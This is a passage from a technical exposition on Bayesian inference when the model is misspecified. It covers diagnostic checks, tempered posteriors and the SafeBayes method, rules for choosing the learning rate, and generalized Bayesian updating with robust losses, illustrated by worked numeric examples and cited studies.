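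The researchers could make this comparison because they had designed the experiment and knew which model was closest. Most users do not know θ*. They can name another hypothesis in advance, but a large lead is then evidence only against that hypothesis. The test also cannot reject every hypothesis in the class at once, because an average of likelihoods cannot exceed the largest of them.

A user can instead compare the averaged forecasts with forecasts from a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. In Grünwald and van Ommen's run, the gap between the two was very large until about 100 observations and then almost disappeared. Some gap is normal while the learner is still uncertain about the parameters, so only a large or persistent one is a warning. Grünwald and van Ommen use the scores of these single hypotheses to choose a learning rate, and a rate well below 1 is a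 similar warning.

The inequality detects misspecification only when averaging helps. It does not detect it for the twenty dishes, where the averaged forecasts have a total log score of 15.2, worse than the 13.9 of a fixed rate of one half.

### Scores on held-out data

Another check is to fit the model to part of the data and score its forecasts on the rest. Ranking models by these scores is not enough, since the best may still be poor. Grünwald and van Ommen note that a Bayes factor already ranks models this way, favouring the one with the lowest total log score when each model forecasts the observations one at a time. To detect a misfit, the user needs an absolute standard, such as the score expected if the model were true. In the earlier example, where the measurements have a variance of 25 and the learner assumes 1, the learner expects an average log score of about 1.4 on new measurements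 but gets about 13.4.

The result depends on how the user splits the data, because a random split hides a change over time that a split by date can expose. If the inspector fits her model to ten of the twenty dishes chosen at random, and five of those ten are positive, she forecasts a 50% chance of infection for each of the others. Her average log score is then 0.69, as she expects. If she fits it to the first ten dishes, she forecasts a chance of 1 in 12 for each of the last ten. She expects an average score of 0.29 but gets 2.48.

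Held-out log scores would not have revealed the large squared errors in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, so a user who cares about squared error should measure it on the held-out data.

### Models that can only be simulated

Some models are so complex that nobody can calculate their likelihood, but simulating data from them is easy. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways of fitting and checking such models. One common method, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a dataset for each, and keeps the values whose simulated summary statistics fall within a chosen tolerance of those of the real data.

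Kelly and colleagues give an example in which no parameter value can match the summaries. In the model, each value in a time series is a random shock of variance 1 plus θ times the previous shock. One summary is the average squared value, and the other is the average product of neighbouring values. Under the model, the first summary averages 1 + θ² and the second averages θ. Under the true process, they average about 0.0007 and 0. Since 1 + θ² is never below 1, the closest match is at θ = 0, where the model's averages are still a distance of about 1 from the true ones.

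Several checks can reveal such a mismatch:

| Check | Sign of a misfit |
|---|---|
| Plot summaries simulated from the prior | The real summaries lie outside their range |
| Lower the tolerance in ABC | The share of accepted values does not fall linearly |
| Train a classifier to distinguish real from simulated data | The classifier is highly accurate |
| Measure a distance between real and simulated data | The distance is larger than the model normally produces |
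| Allow each summary an adjustable error with a prior centred near zero | The posterior for an error moves away from its prior |

The first check is the quickest, and users can do it before fitting anything. But *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, warns that it can miss more complicated discrepancies. For example, two summaries might each be within the normal range but form a combination that the model never produces. The guide suggests estimating the joint distribution of the simulated data and checking whether the real data are exceptionally improbable under it. In *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025) develop a formal test of fit for these models.

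The adjustable errors are more informative because they show which summaries the model cannot match. But any check on summaries misses faults that the summaries don't capture. If the analyst in the time-series example had used only the average product of neighbouring values, θ = 0 would have matched it perfectly.

Many researchers now train neural networks on simulated data to produce the posterior directly. A low error on new simulations shows that the network has learned the simulator, but Kelly and colleagues point out that it does not show how the network will perform on real data that differ from the simulations. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that such networks can produce biased or overconfident posteriors when real data contain patterns absent from the simulations.

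### What the data at hand cannot reveal

None of these checks can find an error in a region with no data. In the earlier dose example, the true curve bends slightly between doses 0 and 1. A test for curvature would usually miss the bend with a hundred patients and certainly find it with a million. But if the benefit rose in a straight line up to dose 1 and collapsed beyond it, the straight-line model would pass every check on the old records, however many patients they covered. Gelman and Shalizi make the same point about theorems like Barron's bound on the averaged forecast, which apply only to past data.

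Detecting a misfit is also easier than explaining it. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) notes that it can be hard to know which parts of a model to improve. The inspector can tell from her p-value of 0.0005 that something changed after the tenth dish, but not what. The new packet of strips may be contaminated, or the kitchen may have started on an infected delivery of chicken. Both explanations predict ten negatives followed by ten positives, so if she adds them to her model, their relative probabilities will depend entirely on her prior. To tell them apart, she could try one of the new strips on a sterile plate. If she has no strips left, she must decide about the restaurant without knowing which explanation is right, or whether either is.

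## Raising the likelihood to a power, and choosing the power

The inspector with the suspect strips knows that her model is wrong but not which part of it to change. A user in this position can keep the model and make the learner respond less strongly to the data. The learner raises the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

p(θ | data, η) ∝ p(θ) × p(data | θ)^η

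The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the usual total gives a tempered posterior. With η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 it stays equal to the prior. With η = 0.5, two observations count as much as one normally would. In the earlier example of a learner who allows only 0.3 and 0.6 as the chance of heads, fifty heads in a hundred tosses gave odds of 800 to 1 for 0.6. With η = 0.5, the odds are the square root of that, 28 to 1.

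### What tempering does to an interval

Suppose again that measurements have a true variance of 4 and the learner assumes 1. With a flat prior, the tempered posterior for the mean has a variance of 1/(ηn), while the average of n measurements has a true variance of 4/n. The two agree when η = 0.25. The nominal 95% interval, which covered the mean only 67% of the time under ordinary Bayes, then covers it 95% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) gives the ideal η for this model as the assumed variance divided by the true one. In other one-parameter models with large samples, the ideal value is V/D, where V and D are the two quantities in the sandwich covariance.

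This corrects the interval for the mean but not the forecasts. To forecast the next measurement, the learner averages the original bell curves, each with a variance of 1, over the tempered posterior. In large samples the forecast still has a variance of about 1, so its 95% interval contains the next measurement only 67% of the time.

A single η also cannot correct every parameter at once, because changing η stretches the posterior by the same factor in every direction. Suppose a learner measures temperature with one gauge and pressure with another, and assumes a variance of 1 for both, when the true variances are 4 for temperature and 1 for pressure. The temperature interval needs η = 0.25 and the pressure interval needs η = 1. If the learner uses 0.25 for both, the pressure interval is twice as wide as it should be. In general, the tempered posterior has covariance V⁻¹/(ηn), which can equal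 the sandwich covariance V⁻¹DV⁻¹/n only if D is a multiple of V.

### Why a small enough power restores concentration

In the regression experiment with half the points at zero, the ordinary posterior put its weight on hypotheses far from θ*, which is a worse fault than having the wrong width. Grünwald and van Ommen explain why a small enough η prevents this. They show that the tempered posterior is also the ordinary posterior of a different model that contains the truth.

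To build the other model, take the true distribution q and multiply it, for each θ, by a power of the likelihood ratio between θ and the closest model:

q_η(y | θ) = q(y) × [p(y | θ) / p(y | θ*)]^η

Nobody can write this model down without knowing q and θ*, but the argument needs only its existence. It has three steps:

1. When θ = θ*, the ratio is 1 and q_η is q itself. The reweighted model therefore contains the truth.
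2. The factors q(y) and p(y | θ*) are the same for every hypothesis, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. What remains is the prior times p(data | θ)^η, which gives the tempered posterior.
3. No average of distributions can be closer to q than q itself, so hypercompression cannot occur in the reweighted model. The posterior must then concentrate on θ*, provided the prior gives enough probability to its neighbourhood.

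The argument requires each q_η to be a genuine probability distribution. Its total must not exceed 1, though it can fall short, since an extra outcome that never occurs can take up the remainder. The fair coin with hypotheses 0.3 and 0.6 shows how this limits η. Here θ* is 0.6, and the reweighted version of the hypothesis 0.3 is as follows:

| η | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
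| 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.661 | 1.015 |
| 0.34 | 0.395 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.420 | 0.575 | 0.996 |

The argument therefore covers values of η up to about 0.34. For the measurements with a true variance of 4, the total for a hypothesis at distance d from the true mean is

exp[ηd²(4η − 1)/2]

which is at most 1 for every d exactly when η ≤ 0.25. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, prove the general version for normal data, where the limit is the assumed variance divided by the true one. In this model the largest η that guarantees concentration is thus the same as the η that gives the right coverage. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since ordinary Bayes finds θ* in both of these small examples without any tempering.

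A smaller η also slows learning. The guaranteed gap in KL divergence between the learner's hypotheses and θ* shrinks roughly like (log n)/(ηn), so halving η about doubles the data the learner needs. The best η is therefore close to the largest value that the argument allows, which depends on the unknown truth.

In the supplement to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen list the failures that tempering cannot repair. It does not help if the prior gives too little probability to the neighbourhood of θ*, as in the examples of Diaconis and Freedman, or if θ* itself is poorly suited to the user's task. But tempering can help even when the model is correct. With any η slightly below 1, the posterior of a correct model concentrates near the truth as long as the prior puts enough probability there, whereas the standard theorems for η = 1 impose further conditions on complex model classes.

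### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data with an algorithm called SafeBayes, which Grünwald had proposed in 2012. It works as follows:

1. List candidate values of η. In the regression experiments these were 1, 2^(−1/3), 2^(−2/3) and so on down to 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004.
2. For one candidate, compute the tempered posterior from the observations before the i-th.
3. Find the log score of each hypothesis on the i-th observation, and average these scores using the posterior weights.
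4. Repeat this for every observation and add up the results.
5. Do the same for the other candidates and choose the η with the lowest total. If there is a tie, take the largest.

The third step is where SafeBayes departs from standard practice. A Bayesian would normally choose η by the log score of the averaged forecast, which takes the average first and the logarithm second. SafeBayes reverses the order:

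score of the averaged forecast = −log [Σ p(θ | past data, η) × p(y | θ)]

SafeBayes score = Σ p(θ | past data, η) × [−log p(y | θ)]

Suppose half the posterior weight is on a hypothesis that gave the outcome a probability of 0.9, and half on one that gave it 0.1. The averaged forecast is 0.5, with a log score of 0.69. The SafeBayes score is the average of the two hypotheses' log scores, 0.11 and 2.30, which is 1.20. The SafeBayes score is never lower than the score of the averaged forecast, and the gap grows as the hypotheses disagree more.

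Hypercompression improves the score of the averaged forecast, so choosing η by that score tends to give a value near 1, where the failure occurs. The SafeBayes score avoids this problem because no single hypothesis has a better expected log score than θ*. Its total can therefore come close to that of θ* only if most of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that are nearly as good.

Grünwald and van Ommen confirmed this in a version of their experiment that used all 50 covariates. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian score gave very bad results when the model was wrong, and so did putting a prior on η and averaging over it. Leave-one-out cross-validation with the log score also failed. Cross-validation with squared error predicted well but gave no measure of how accurate the predictions were.

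SafeBayes did much better on the same data. To reach a given squared error, it needed about twice as many observations as when the model was correct, as a good method should. It soon identified the right number of covariates, and raising the maximum from 50 to 100 hardly affected its results. The chosen η was consistently below 1, and was about 0.4 in one version with polynomials. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes in the experiments that averaged over model sizes. It did better in those that used all 50 covariates, because the prior gave high probability to coefficients much larger than the true ones.

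The theory is weaker than these results. Grünwald and van Ommen report a 2012 theorem that SafeBayes concentrates on θ*. The theorem assumes that the ratio between any two hypotheses' probabilities for an outcome never exceeds some fixed number. Regression with normal noise violates this, since the ratio between two bell curves grows without limit in the tails. Also, the theorem applies to the average of all the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final one. They suspect that neither restriction is essential, but they call the belief that SafeBayes always finds a suitable η "a leap of faith".

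The η that SafeBayes chooses depends on the order of the data even when the order is meaningless, so two analysts who shuffle the same records differently can get different posteriors. A leave-one-out version that uses the SafeBayes score avoids this and performed about as well, but it has no comparable theory. SafeBayes also requires a lot of computation. With 25 candidate values of η and a thousand observations, it has to compute 25,000 posteriors.

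### Evidence from generalized linear models

Generalized linear models extend linear regression to other kinds of outcome, such as the yes-or-no outcomes of logistic regression. De Heide and colleagues prove that in these models, some positive η meets the condition of the reweighting argument even if the model's noise assumption is badly wrong. The proof assumes that extreme outcomes are exponentially rare, that inputs and parameters stay within fixed limits, and that some hypothesis gives the right average outcome at every input. De Heide and colleagues think the last assumption is often unnecessary, but they have not proved this.

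Their experiments also test whether a better prior would make tempering unnecessary. The Bayesian lasso, whose prior favours small coefficients, had handled Grünwald and van Ommen's original design. But when de Heide and colleagues used 201 sine and cosine curves as covariates, again with about half the points at zero, it fitted the noise. Its squared error at first increased as the sample grew, as did that of the horseshoe, another popular prior for problems with many irrelevant covariates. The lasso with SafeBayes performed far better. In a similar test of logistic regression with 25 irrelevant features, η = 0.125 gave clearly better log scores than η = 1.

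The gains were smaller on the Seattle and London data from de Heide's preliminary study. De Heide and colleagues measured the mean squared error on held-out data:

| Data | Horseshoe | Bayesian lasso | Lasso with SafeBayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle temperature | 6.53 | 6.16 | 6.04 |
| London air pollution | 1169 | 1201 | 1142 |

SafeBayes reduced the lasso's error by 2% in Seattle and 5% in London, so the failure was much milder here than in the constructed examples.

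The best η can also be above 1. De Heide and colleagues found this in logistic regression when the prior was centred on zero and the best coefficients were far from zero. A larger η helps in that case because it reduces the prior's influence.

### Three other ways to choose the power

Wu and Martin compare SafeBayes with three rules that other statisticians have proposed. Holmes and Walker's information matching asks how much an observation should change the learner's beliefs. It chooses η so that the expected change from an observation, under the true distribution, equals the change that ordinary Bayes would produce if the closest model were true. The measure of change is the average squared difference between the slopes of the log posterior and the log prior. This grows with η², so the rule is

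η = √(expected change under the closest model / expected change under the truth)

For measurements with an assumed variance of 1 and a true variance of 4, and a prior with variance τ² centred on the true mean, this gives η = √[(1 + τ²)/(4 + τ²)]. This value lies between 0.5 and 1, but correct coverage requires 0.25. Even with η = 0.5, a nominal 95% interval covers the mean only about 83% of the time in large samples.

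Lyddon, Holmes and Walker use the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observations random weights, refits the model and repeats this many times. In large samples the refitted estimates vary according to the sandwich covariance. The rule then chooses the η that best matches the tempered posterior to this variation:

η = tr(VD⁻¹V) / tr(V)

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one parameter, the formula reduces to V/D, which is 0.25 for the measurements. For the temperature and pressure gauges, the full formula gives 0.625, a compromise that results in coverage of about 79% for the temperature interval and about 99% for the pressure interval.

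Syring and Martin's calibration rule targets coverage directly. It resamples the original data with replacement many times and computes a 95% credible region from each resampled dataset. It then adjusts η until 95% of these regions contain the estimate from the original data.

Wu and Martin first tested the rules on normal measurements, using a model that assumed the wrong variance. The bootstrap and calibration rules kept coverage near 95% however wrong the variance was. Under SafeBayes and information matching, coverage fell well below 95% as the error in the variance grew.

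They then simulated a linear regression in which the size of the errors depended on one covariate. In the most extreme version, the standard deviation was 0.01 at the lowest 5% of that covariate's values, 1 at the highest 5% and 0.1 in between. The table gives the average η and the coverage of a nominal 95% region for all the coefficients together, over 1,000 datasets:

| Rule | η, 100 observations | Coverage | η, 400 observations | Coverage |
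|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Information matching | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Bayesian bootstrap | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

The bootstrap rule chose powers above 1, which made an overconfident posterior even narrower. Calibration did best, but this result is for the joint region and doesn't guarantee the right coverage for each coefficient. The comparison also favours calibration because it is designed for coverage, whereas SafeBayes is designed to find the closest model. The average error of the estimates was about the same under every rule. When the errors were heavy-tailed but equally variable everywhere, all the rules except the bootstrap came close to 95% coverage.

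No rule worked in the hardest version of a medical example. The goal was to find the improvement in a diagnostic measure, such as blood pressure, above which patients are more likely than not to say that a treatment helped. Wu and Martin fitted a logistic curve to data that followed a different curve. Depending on the rule, nominal 95% intervals covered the true threshold about 73% to 75% of the time with 100 patients, but only 23% to 29% of the time with 400. The intervals were narrowing around the threshold of the closest logistic curve, which differed from the true threshold, and tempering could not move them.

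### Guarantees when the data choose the power

Most theorems about tempered posteriors treat η as a fixed number, although in practice it depends on the data. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, allow η to depend on the data in any way and ask how fast it can shrink as the sample grows. They find two thresholds for models with a fixed number of parameters:

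- If η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the tempered posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance V⁻¹/(ηn). If η shrinks as fast as 1/n, the product ηn stops growing, and the prior keeps its influence however much data arrives.
- If η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the mean of the tempered posterior is also as accurate as the maximum-likelihood estimate in large samples. The two differ by about 1/(ηn), which is then small compared with the sampling error of about 1/√n.

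With 10,000 observations, the thresholds are very roughly 0.0001 and 0.01. These results describe the posterior's shape and centre but do not guarantee correct coverage, which still depends on η.

Ray and colleagues then simulated linear regressions with up to 5,000 observations, some of them misspecified because the model omitted a relevant covariate. SafeBayes and leave-one-out cross-validation with squared error gave values of η that settled near a constant. Bayesian cross-validation, which scores the averaged forecast on each left-out observation, gave values that shrank like n^(−1.04) when the model was wrong, which is too fast for either guarantee to apply. A likely reason is that the omitted covariate made the outcomes more variable than the model allowed, and the rule could widen the forecasts only by keeping the coefficients uncertain.

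When the model was correct, Bayesian cross-validation chose an effectively infinite η in about half of the datasets, and values that shrank like n^(−0.63) in the rest. An infinite η collapses the posterior onto the maximum-likelihood estimate and leaves no uncertainty. Choosing η by the squared error on a single held-out test set produced the same split whether the model was right or wrong. One analyst could therefore report no uncertainty while another, with equally good data from the same source, reported far too much.

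Ray and colleagues repeated the exercise with subsamples from a survey of the wages of 28,155 American men. SafeBayes gave values of η close to 1, Bayesian cross-validation always gave an effectively infinite η, and the single test set again gave a mixture. So the choice of rule can matter more than the degree of misspecification. The theorems do not cover model classes that grow with the data, where hypercompression is most damaging.

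### Tempering a search

Bayesian optimisation searches for the highest point of an unknown function that can be evaluated only a limited number of times. After each noisy evaluation, the algorithm updates a Gaussian process model, which is a probability distribution over functions, and uses it to choose the next point to evaluate. Because the search concentrates on the most promising region so far, the model can become overconfident there and the search can stop exploring elsewhere. In *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, Li and Luo (2026) temper the update, which for this model is equivalent to raising the assumed noise variance from σ² to σ²/η.

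They prove an upper bound on regret, the total shortfall compared with evaluating the best point every time. One part of the bound comes from noise and shrinks as η falls. Another comes from smoothing the data too heavily and does not shrink, so a very small η can make the bound worse.

To choose η during the search, Li and Luo adapt information matching:

η = min{1, √[(P + σ²)/(P + E)]}

P is the model's average predicted variance for the function at the points tried so far, σ² is the estimated noise variance, and E is the average squared prediction error. If E is at most σ², η is 1. If the model is correct, E should be about P + σ², so η is still somewhat below 1 early in the search and approaches 1 as P shrinks. If P is negligible and E is 4σ², η is 0.5.

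Li and Luo tested this on 61 benchmark problems with five runs each. With normal noise and expected improvement, a standard rule for choosing the next point, the tempered search ended closer to the maximum on 39 problems and farther from it on 17. When the noise varied with location, it ended closer on 36 and farther on 18. The results were mixed when the noise was heavy-tailed. Tempering did better in nine of the twelve combinations of noise and search rule, and tied in one. This is reasonable evidence that tempering helps when a model is overconfident. However, the regret bound applies only to a fixed η, and Li and Luo leave a bound for their adaptive rule as an open problem.

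### What no power can change

Every rule in this section changes how much the learner trusts the data, and in the dose example that makes no difference to the decision. The clinic fits a straight line to the benefits of doses between 0 and 1. With a flat prior, Grünwald and van Ommen's formula for the tempered posterior mean in linear regression becomes

(η XᵀX)⁻¹ (η Xᵀy) = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where X holds the doses, with a column of ones for the intercept, and y the benefits. The two factors of η cancel, so the average line is still 0.8x + 0.033 for any η above zero. An agent that maximises expected benefit still predicts a benefit of 8.03 from dose 10 and chooses it, and the true benefit is still −10. A bell-curve prior centred on zero for both the slope and the intercept, with no correlation between them, would make the line flatter. But the slope would stay positive at every η above zero, so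 the agent would choose the same dose.

Tempering widens the interval around the prediction, which could warn a more cautious agent. But the line fits the old records so well that a rule designed to give correct coverage would set η close to 1. With a million patients, the 95% interval for dose 10 would reach down to the true benefit only if η were about one in eight million, which would give the clinic's records the weight of about an eighth of one patient.

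## Updating on a loss instead of a likelihood

Tempering changes how quickly a posterior narrows, but it doesn't change θ*. If θ* is the wrong target, as it was for someone who wanted to know a typical income, the learner needs a different measure of fit. Bayes' rule is one case of a more general procedure that lets the learner choose that measure.

### Bayes' rule as an optimisation problem

Suppose that a learner has seen the data and must choose a distribution q over the hypotheses. It could choose the q that minimises

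(average loss of the hypotheses, weighted by q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

where the loss of a hypothesis is its total log score, −log p(data | θ). The first term alone would put all the weight on the best-fitting hypothesis. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the prior.

Suppose a learner allows two values for a coin's chance of heads, 0.3 and 0.6, gives them equal prior probabilities and sees one head. The losses are 1.20 for 0.3 and 0.51 for 0.6.

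| Weight on 0.6 | Average loss | KL from the prior | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (the prior) | 0.857 | 0 | 0.857 |
| 2/3 | 0.742 | 0.057 | 0.799 |
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 1.204 |

The sum is smallest at a weight of 2/3, which is also the answer that Bayes' rule gives.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, keep the optimisation problem but let the user choose the loss. Write L(θ) for the total loss of θ on the data, π(θ) for the prior and η for a positive number that sets the weight of the loss. The quantity to minimise is

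Σ q(θ) × η L(θ) + Σ q(θ) log [q(θ) / π(θ)]

Now define

q*(θ) = π(θ) exp(−η L(θ)) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting q* turns the quantity into KL(q ‖ q*) − log Z. Only the first part depends on q, and it reaches its minimum of zero when q = q*. The solution q* is the generalized posterior. With the log score as the loss, it is the ordinary posterior if η = 1 and a tempered one if η is smaller.

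Jewson points out that this derivation doesn't need a true hypothesis. The user only has to agree that the sum of the two terms is a good measure of how suitable a posterior is.

### Two batches must give the same answer as one

Bissiri and colleagues defend the choice of KL divergence as the penalty with a coherence requirement. Updating on half the data, then using the result as the prior for the other half, must give the same posterior as updating on all the data at once.

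The exponential formula gives the same result whether a learner updates on two batches in turn or once on their total loss, because exp(−a) × exp(−b) = exp(−(a + b)). Most other formulas give different results. Suppose a learner multiplied each prior probability by 1/(1 + loss) instead. If hypothesis A has a loss of 1 in each batch and B has none, two updates from even odds give 4 to 1 for B, but a single update on the total loss of 2 gives 3 to 1.

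In a second derivation, Bissiri and colleagues start from the coherence requirement and four further assumptions:

- Ruling out some hypotheses before the update has the same effect as ruling them out afterwards.
- A larger loss for some hypotheses, with the rest unchanged, lowers their posterior probability.
- If all hypotheses have the same loss, the posterior equals the prior.
- Adding the same constant to every hypothesis's loss changes nothing.

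They prove that these assumptions lead to the exponential formula when there are three hypotheses, so no other formula can work for model classes of every size. The assumptions don't determine η, since the formula satisfies them for any positive value.

*Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) treats the coherence requirement as an axiom for any belief update. It also considers losses that depend on the prior, and for these it is less clear that the requirement singles out one update.

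### How the loss determines the target

The log odds between two hypotheses a and b are now

log prior odds + η × [L(b) − L(a)]

When one hypothesis in a finite model class has a smaller expected loss than all the others, the posterior concentrates on it, by the same argument as for the log score.

Suppose five people earn 20, 25, 30, 45 and 130 thousand dollars, and θ is a single figure meant to represent them. The median is 30 and the mean is 50.

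| θ | Total absolute loss, Σ\|y − θ\| | Total squared loss, Σ(y − θ)² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 130 | 10,350 |
| 50 | 160 | 8,350 |

Raising θ by a dollar adds a dollar to the absolute loss for everyone who earns less than θ and removes a dollar for everyone who earns more. The two effects balance at the median, where half the people are on each side. With squared loss, each person's effect is proportional to their distance from θ, and the effects balance at the mean. If the top earner got a raise of 100 thousand dollars, the mean would rise to 70 thousand and the median would stay at 30 thousand.

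Suppose incomes in a large population have a median of 30,000 dollars and the skewed distribution from the earlier example. As the sample grows, the squared-loss posterior concentrates around the mean, about 49,500 dollars, and the absolute-loss posterior concentrates around the median. Neither update requires a model of the whole income distribution.

Using a loss can also simplify harder problems. Bissiri and colleagues look for genetic markers linked to survival in 918 patients with colon cancer. A standard Bayesian analysis would need to model how the risk of death changes over time, even though they weren't interested in that. They use a loss that depends only on the order in which the deaths occurred, so they don't need to model the change in risk.

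### Losses that are less sensitive to outliers

A user may want to keep a full probability model and still reduce the influence of outliers. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* proposes replacing KL with another divergence between the model and the truth, and using the matching loss in the update. For the β-divergence, the loss of θ on an observation y is

−(1/β) p(y | θ)^β + (1/(1 + β)) ∫ p(z | θ)^(1+β) dz

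with β above zero. As β approaches zero, the update approaches ordinary Bayes.

For the mean of a bell curve, this multiplies each observation's influence by p(y | θ)^β. With β = 0.22, an observation two standard deviations from the centre has 64% of the weight of one at the centre. At five standard deviations it has 6%, and at ten almost none.

*On the Stability of General Bayesian Inference* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2023) tests this value of β on 1,000 simulated measurements. About 90% come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the rest from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 3. The closest single bell curve in KL divergence has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2.0, so it describes neither group well. The β-divergence posterior's forecasts match the main group. The paper also compares a bell curve with a Student's t distribution that looks almost identical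 on a graph but has heavier tails. Ordinary updating on the same data gives very different forecasts under the two models, while the β-divergence update gives similar ones.

The price is precision when the model is correct, because the update also gives less weight to genuine observations in the tails. The sandwich formula gives the cost for the mean of a bell curve with known variance. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (2026) reports it for an example in which engineers test products to failure under increasing stress. The table shows the efficiency, the share of the data that maximum likelihood would need for the same precision:

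| β | Mean of a bell curve | Life test, first parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 65% | 91.6% |

In both examples, then, a small β adds robustness with little loss of efficiency, but the loss from a large β varies a lot between models. *On default priors for robust Bayesian estimation with divergences* (2020) reports no known optimal setting for losses of this kind, and suggests deciding on an acceptable efficiency and then choosing the β that gives it. For the mean of a normal distribution, an efficiency of 95% corresponds to a β of about 0.22.

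When each observation consists of many numbers, its probability density can be tiny under every hypothesis. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* warns that a poorly chosen β can then leave most of the data with almost no influence on the update. Some other divergences, such as the Hellinger distance, avoid this but require an estimate of the true density. That estimate changes when the data arrive in batches, so the update no longer meets the coherence requirement exactly.

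### A loss has no natural scale

Multiplying a loss by ten doesn't change which hypothesis has the smallest expected loss, but it makes the posterior as narrow as if the learner had seen every observation ten times. Even a change of units can narrow the posterior, since recording the incomes in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes every absolute loss a thousand times larger. With the log score, a change of units doesn't affect the posterior, because it multiplies the density of an observation by the same factor under every hypothesis.

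Leaving η at 1 can therefore give meaningless intervals. For the population with a median income of 30,000 dollars, with incomes measured in thousands, a nominal 95% interval would cover the median only about 25% of the time in large samples. The ideal value of η is again V/D, now calculated from the chosen loss. For the median, this is twice the density of incomes at the median, or about 0.027. Several of the rules for choosing the power of a likelihood also apply to a loss.

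Bissiri and colleagues suggest other rules, some of which rely on the prior. One sets η so that, before any data arrive, the expected loss from one observation equals the expected loss from the prior. With squared loss and a bell-curve prior, this gives η = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the data. This value also gives correct coverage. They advise against the rule when the prior is flat, because it would then set η to zero.

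Such rules can leave a good deal of freedom in choosing η. In *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker group sixteen southern US states by their votes in presidential elections. Two settings of their calibration rule give η = 0.0036 and η = 0.0012. They describe η as "quite stable", but evidence that multiplies the odds by 1,000 at the first value multiplies them by only 10 at the second.

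The Q-posterior, a method by Frazier and colleagues that Nott and colleagues review, avoids the choice of η. With one parameter, write m(θ) for the slope of the total loss at θ and W for the estimated variance of the slope for a single observation. The Q-posterior is proportional to

π(θ) × W^(−1/2) × exp(−m(θ)² / (2nW))

Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both m² and W by a hundred, so the exponent stays the same. In large samples the intervals have the right coverage, and the method can also give the right coverage for several parameters at once, which a single η generally cannot. The drawback is that m(θ)² is the square of a sum over all the data, so updating in two batches gives a slightly different result from updating in one.

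### Several decisions and one loss

A posterior built on one loss may be of little use for another decision. The seller from the earlier example, who has to decide how much stock to order, could let θ be the size of the order and use its cost as the loss. The posterior would then concentrate around the best order at current costs, but it would contain no information about the best order after the costs change. Updating again with the new loss requires the sales records, which someone who receives only the posterior does not have.

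*Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* recommends its divergence-based losses partly because they keep a full model that can serve many decisions. It singles out the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If this distance between the forecast and the truth is at most ε, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, then acting on the forecast gives an expected utility within 2ε of the best possible, whatever the decision.

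KL divergence can be a poor guide by this standard. Suppose a model gives zero probability to an event that happens 1% of the time and is otherwise accurate. Its total variation distance from the truth is 0.01, so decisions based on it lose at most 0.02. Its KL divergence is infinite, and an ordinary posterior gives the model zero probability once the event occurs. But the guarantee is useful only if utilities are bounded. A bookmaker who offered unlimited odds against the event could be ruined by it, and would be better off with the log score. Total variation is also hard to use with many variables, because the update requires an estimate of the true density.

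### Whether the result is still a belief

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) argue in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that most generalized posteriors are not beliefs. They show that a generalized posterior is an ordinary posterior under some likelihood only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that doesn't depend on θ. They call the others "decision posteriors", which are rules for choosing θ at random with certain weights. The prior is then a default rule that the user departs from reluctantly.

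Their test is to add up exp(−η × loss) over all possible observations. The total must be finite and the same for every θ. Absolute loss passes because the total is always 2/η, and the posterior for the median is the one a Laplace distribution would give. The β-divergence loss for the mean of a bell curve fails because it levels off for distant observations, which makes the total infinite.

In ordinary Bayes, users can compare two models by the ratio of their values of Z, which is the Bayes factor. With a general loss, adding 5 to one model's total loss at every parameter value leaves its posterior unchanged but, at η = 1, divides its Z by about 148. Two analysts with identical posteriors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which model the data favour. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing the models' forecasts on new data instead.

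Bissiri and colleagues treat the θ with the smallest expected loss as a definite unknown quantity, like the median income of a country. They argue that a person can have beliefs about it before seeing any data and can learn about it from the data, so there must be some correct way to update. They therefore reject the idea that their posterior is an approximation or a substitute for something else. They consider losses more fundamental than probability models, because an analyst with a false model has no true θ to hold beliefs about. *A Definition of Conditional Probability with Non-Stochastic Information* extends the update to information that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that θ is close to zero. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* accepts the practical consequence that a user must be willing to offer bets at the posterior's odds.

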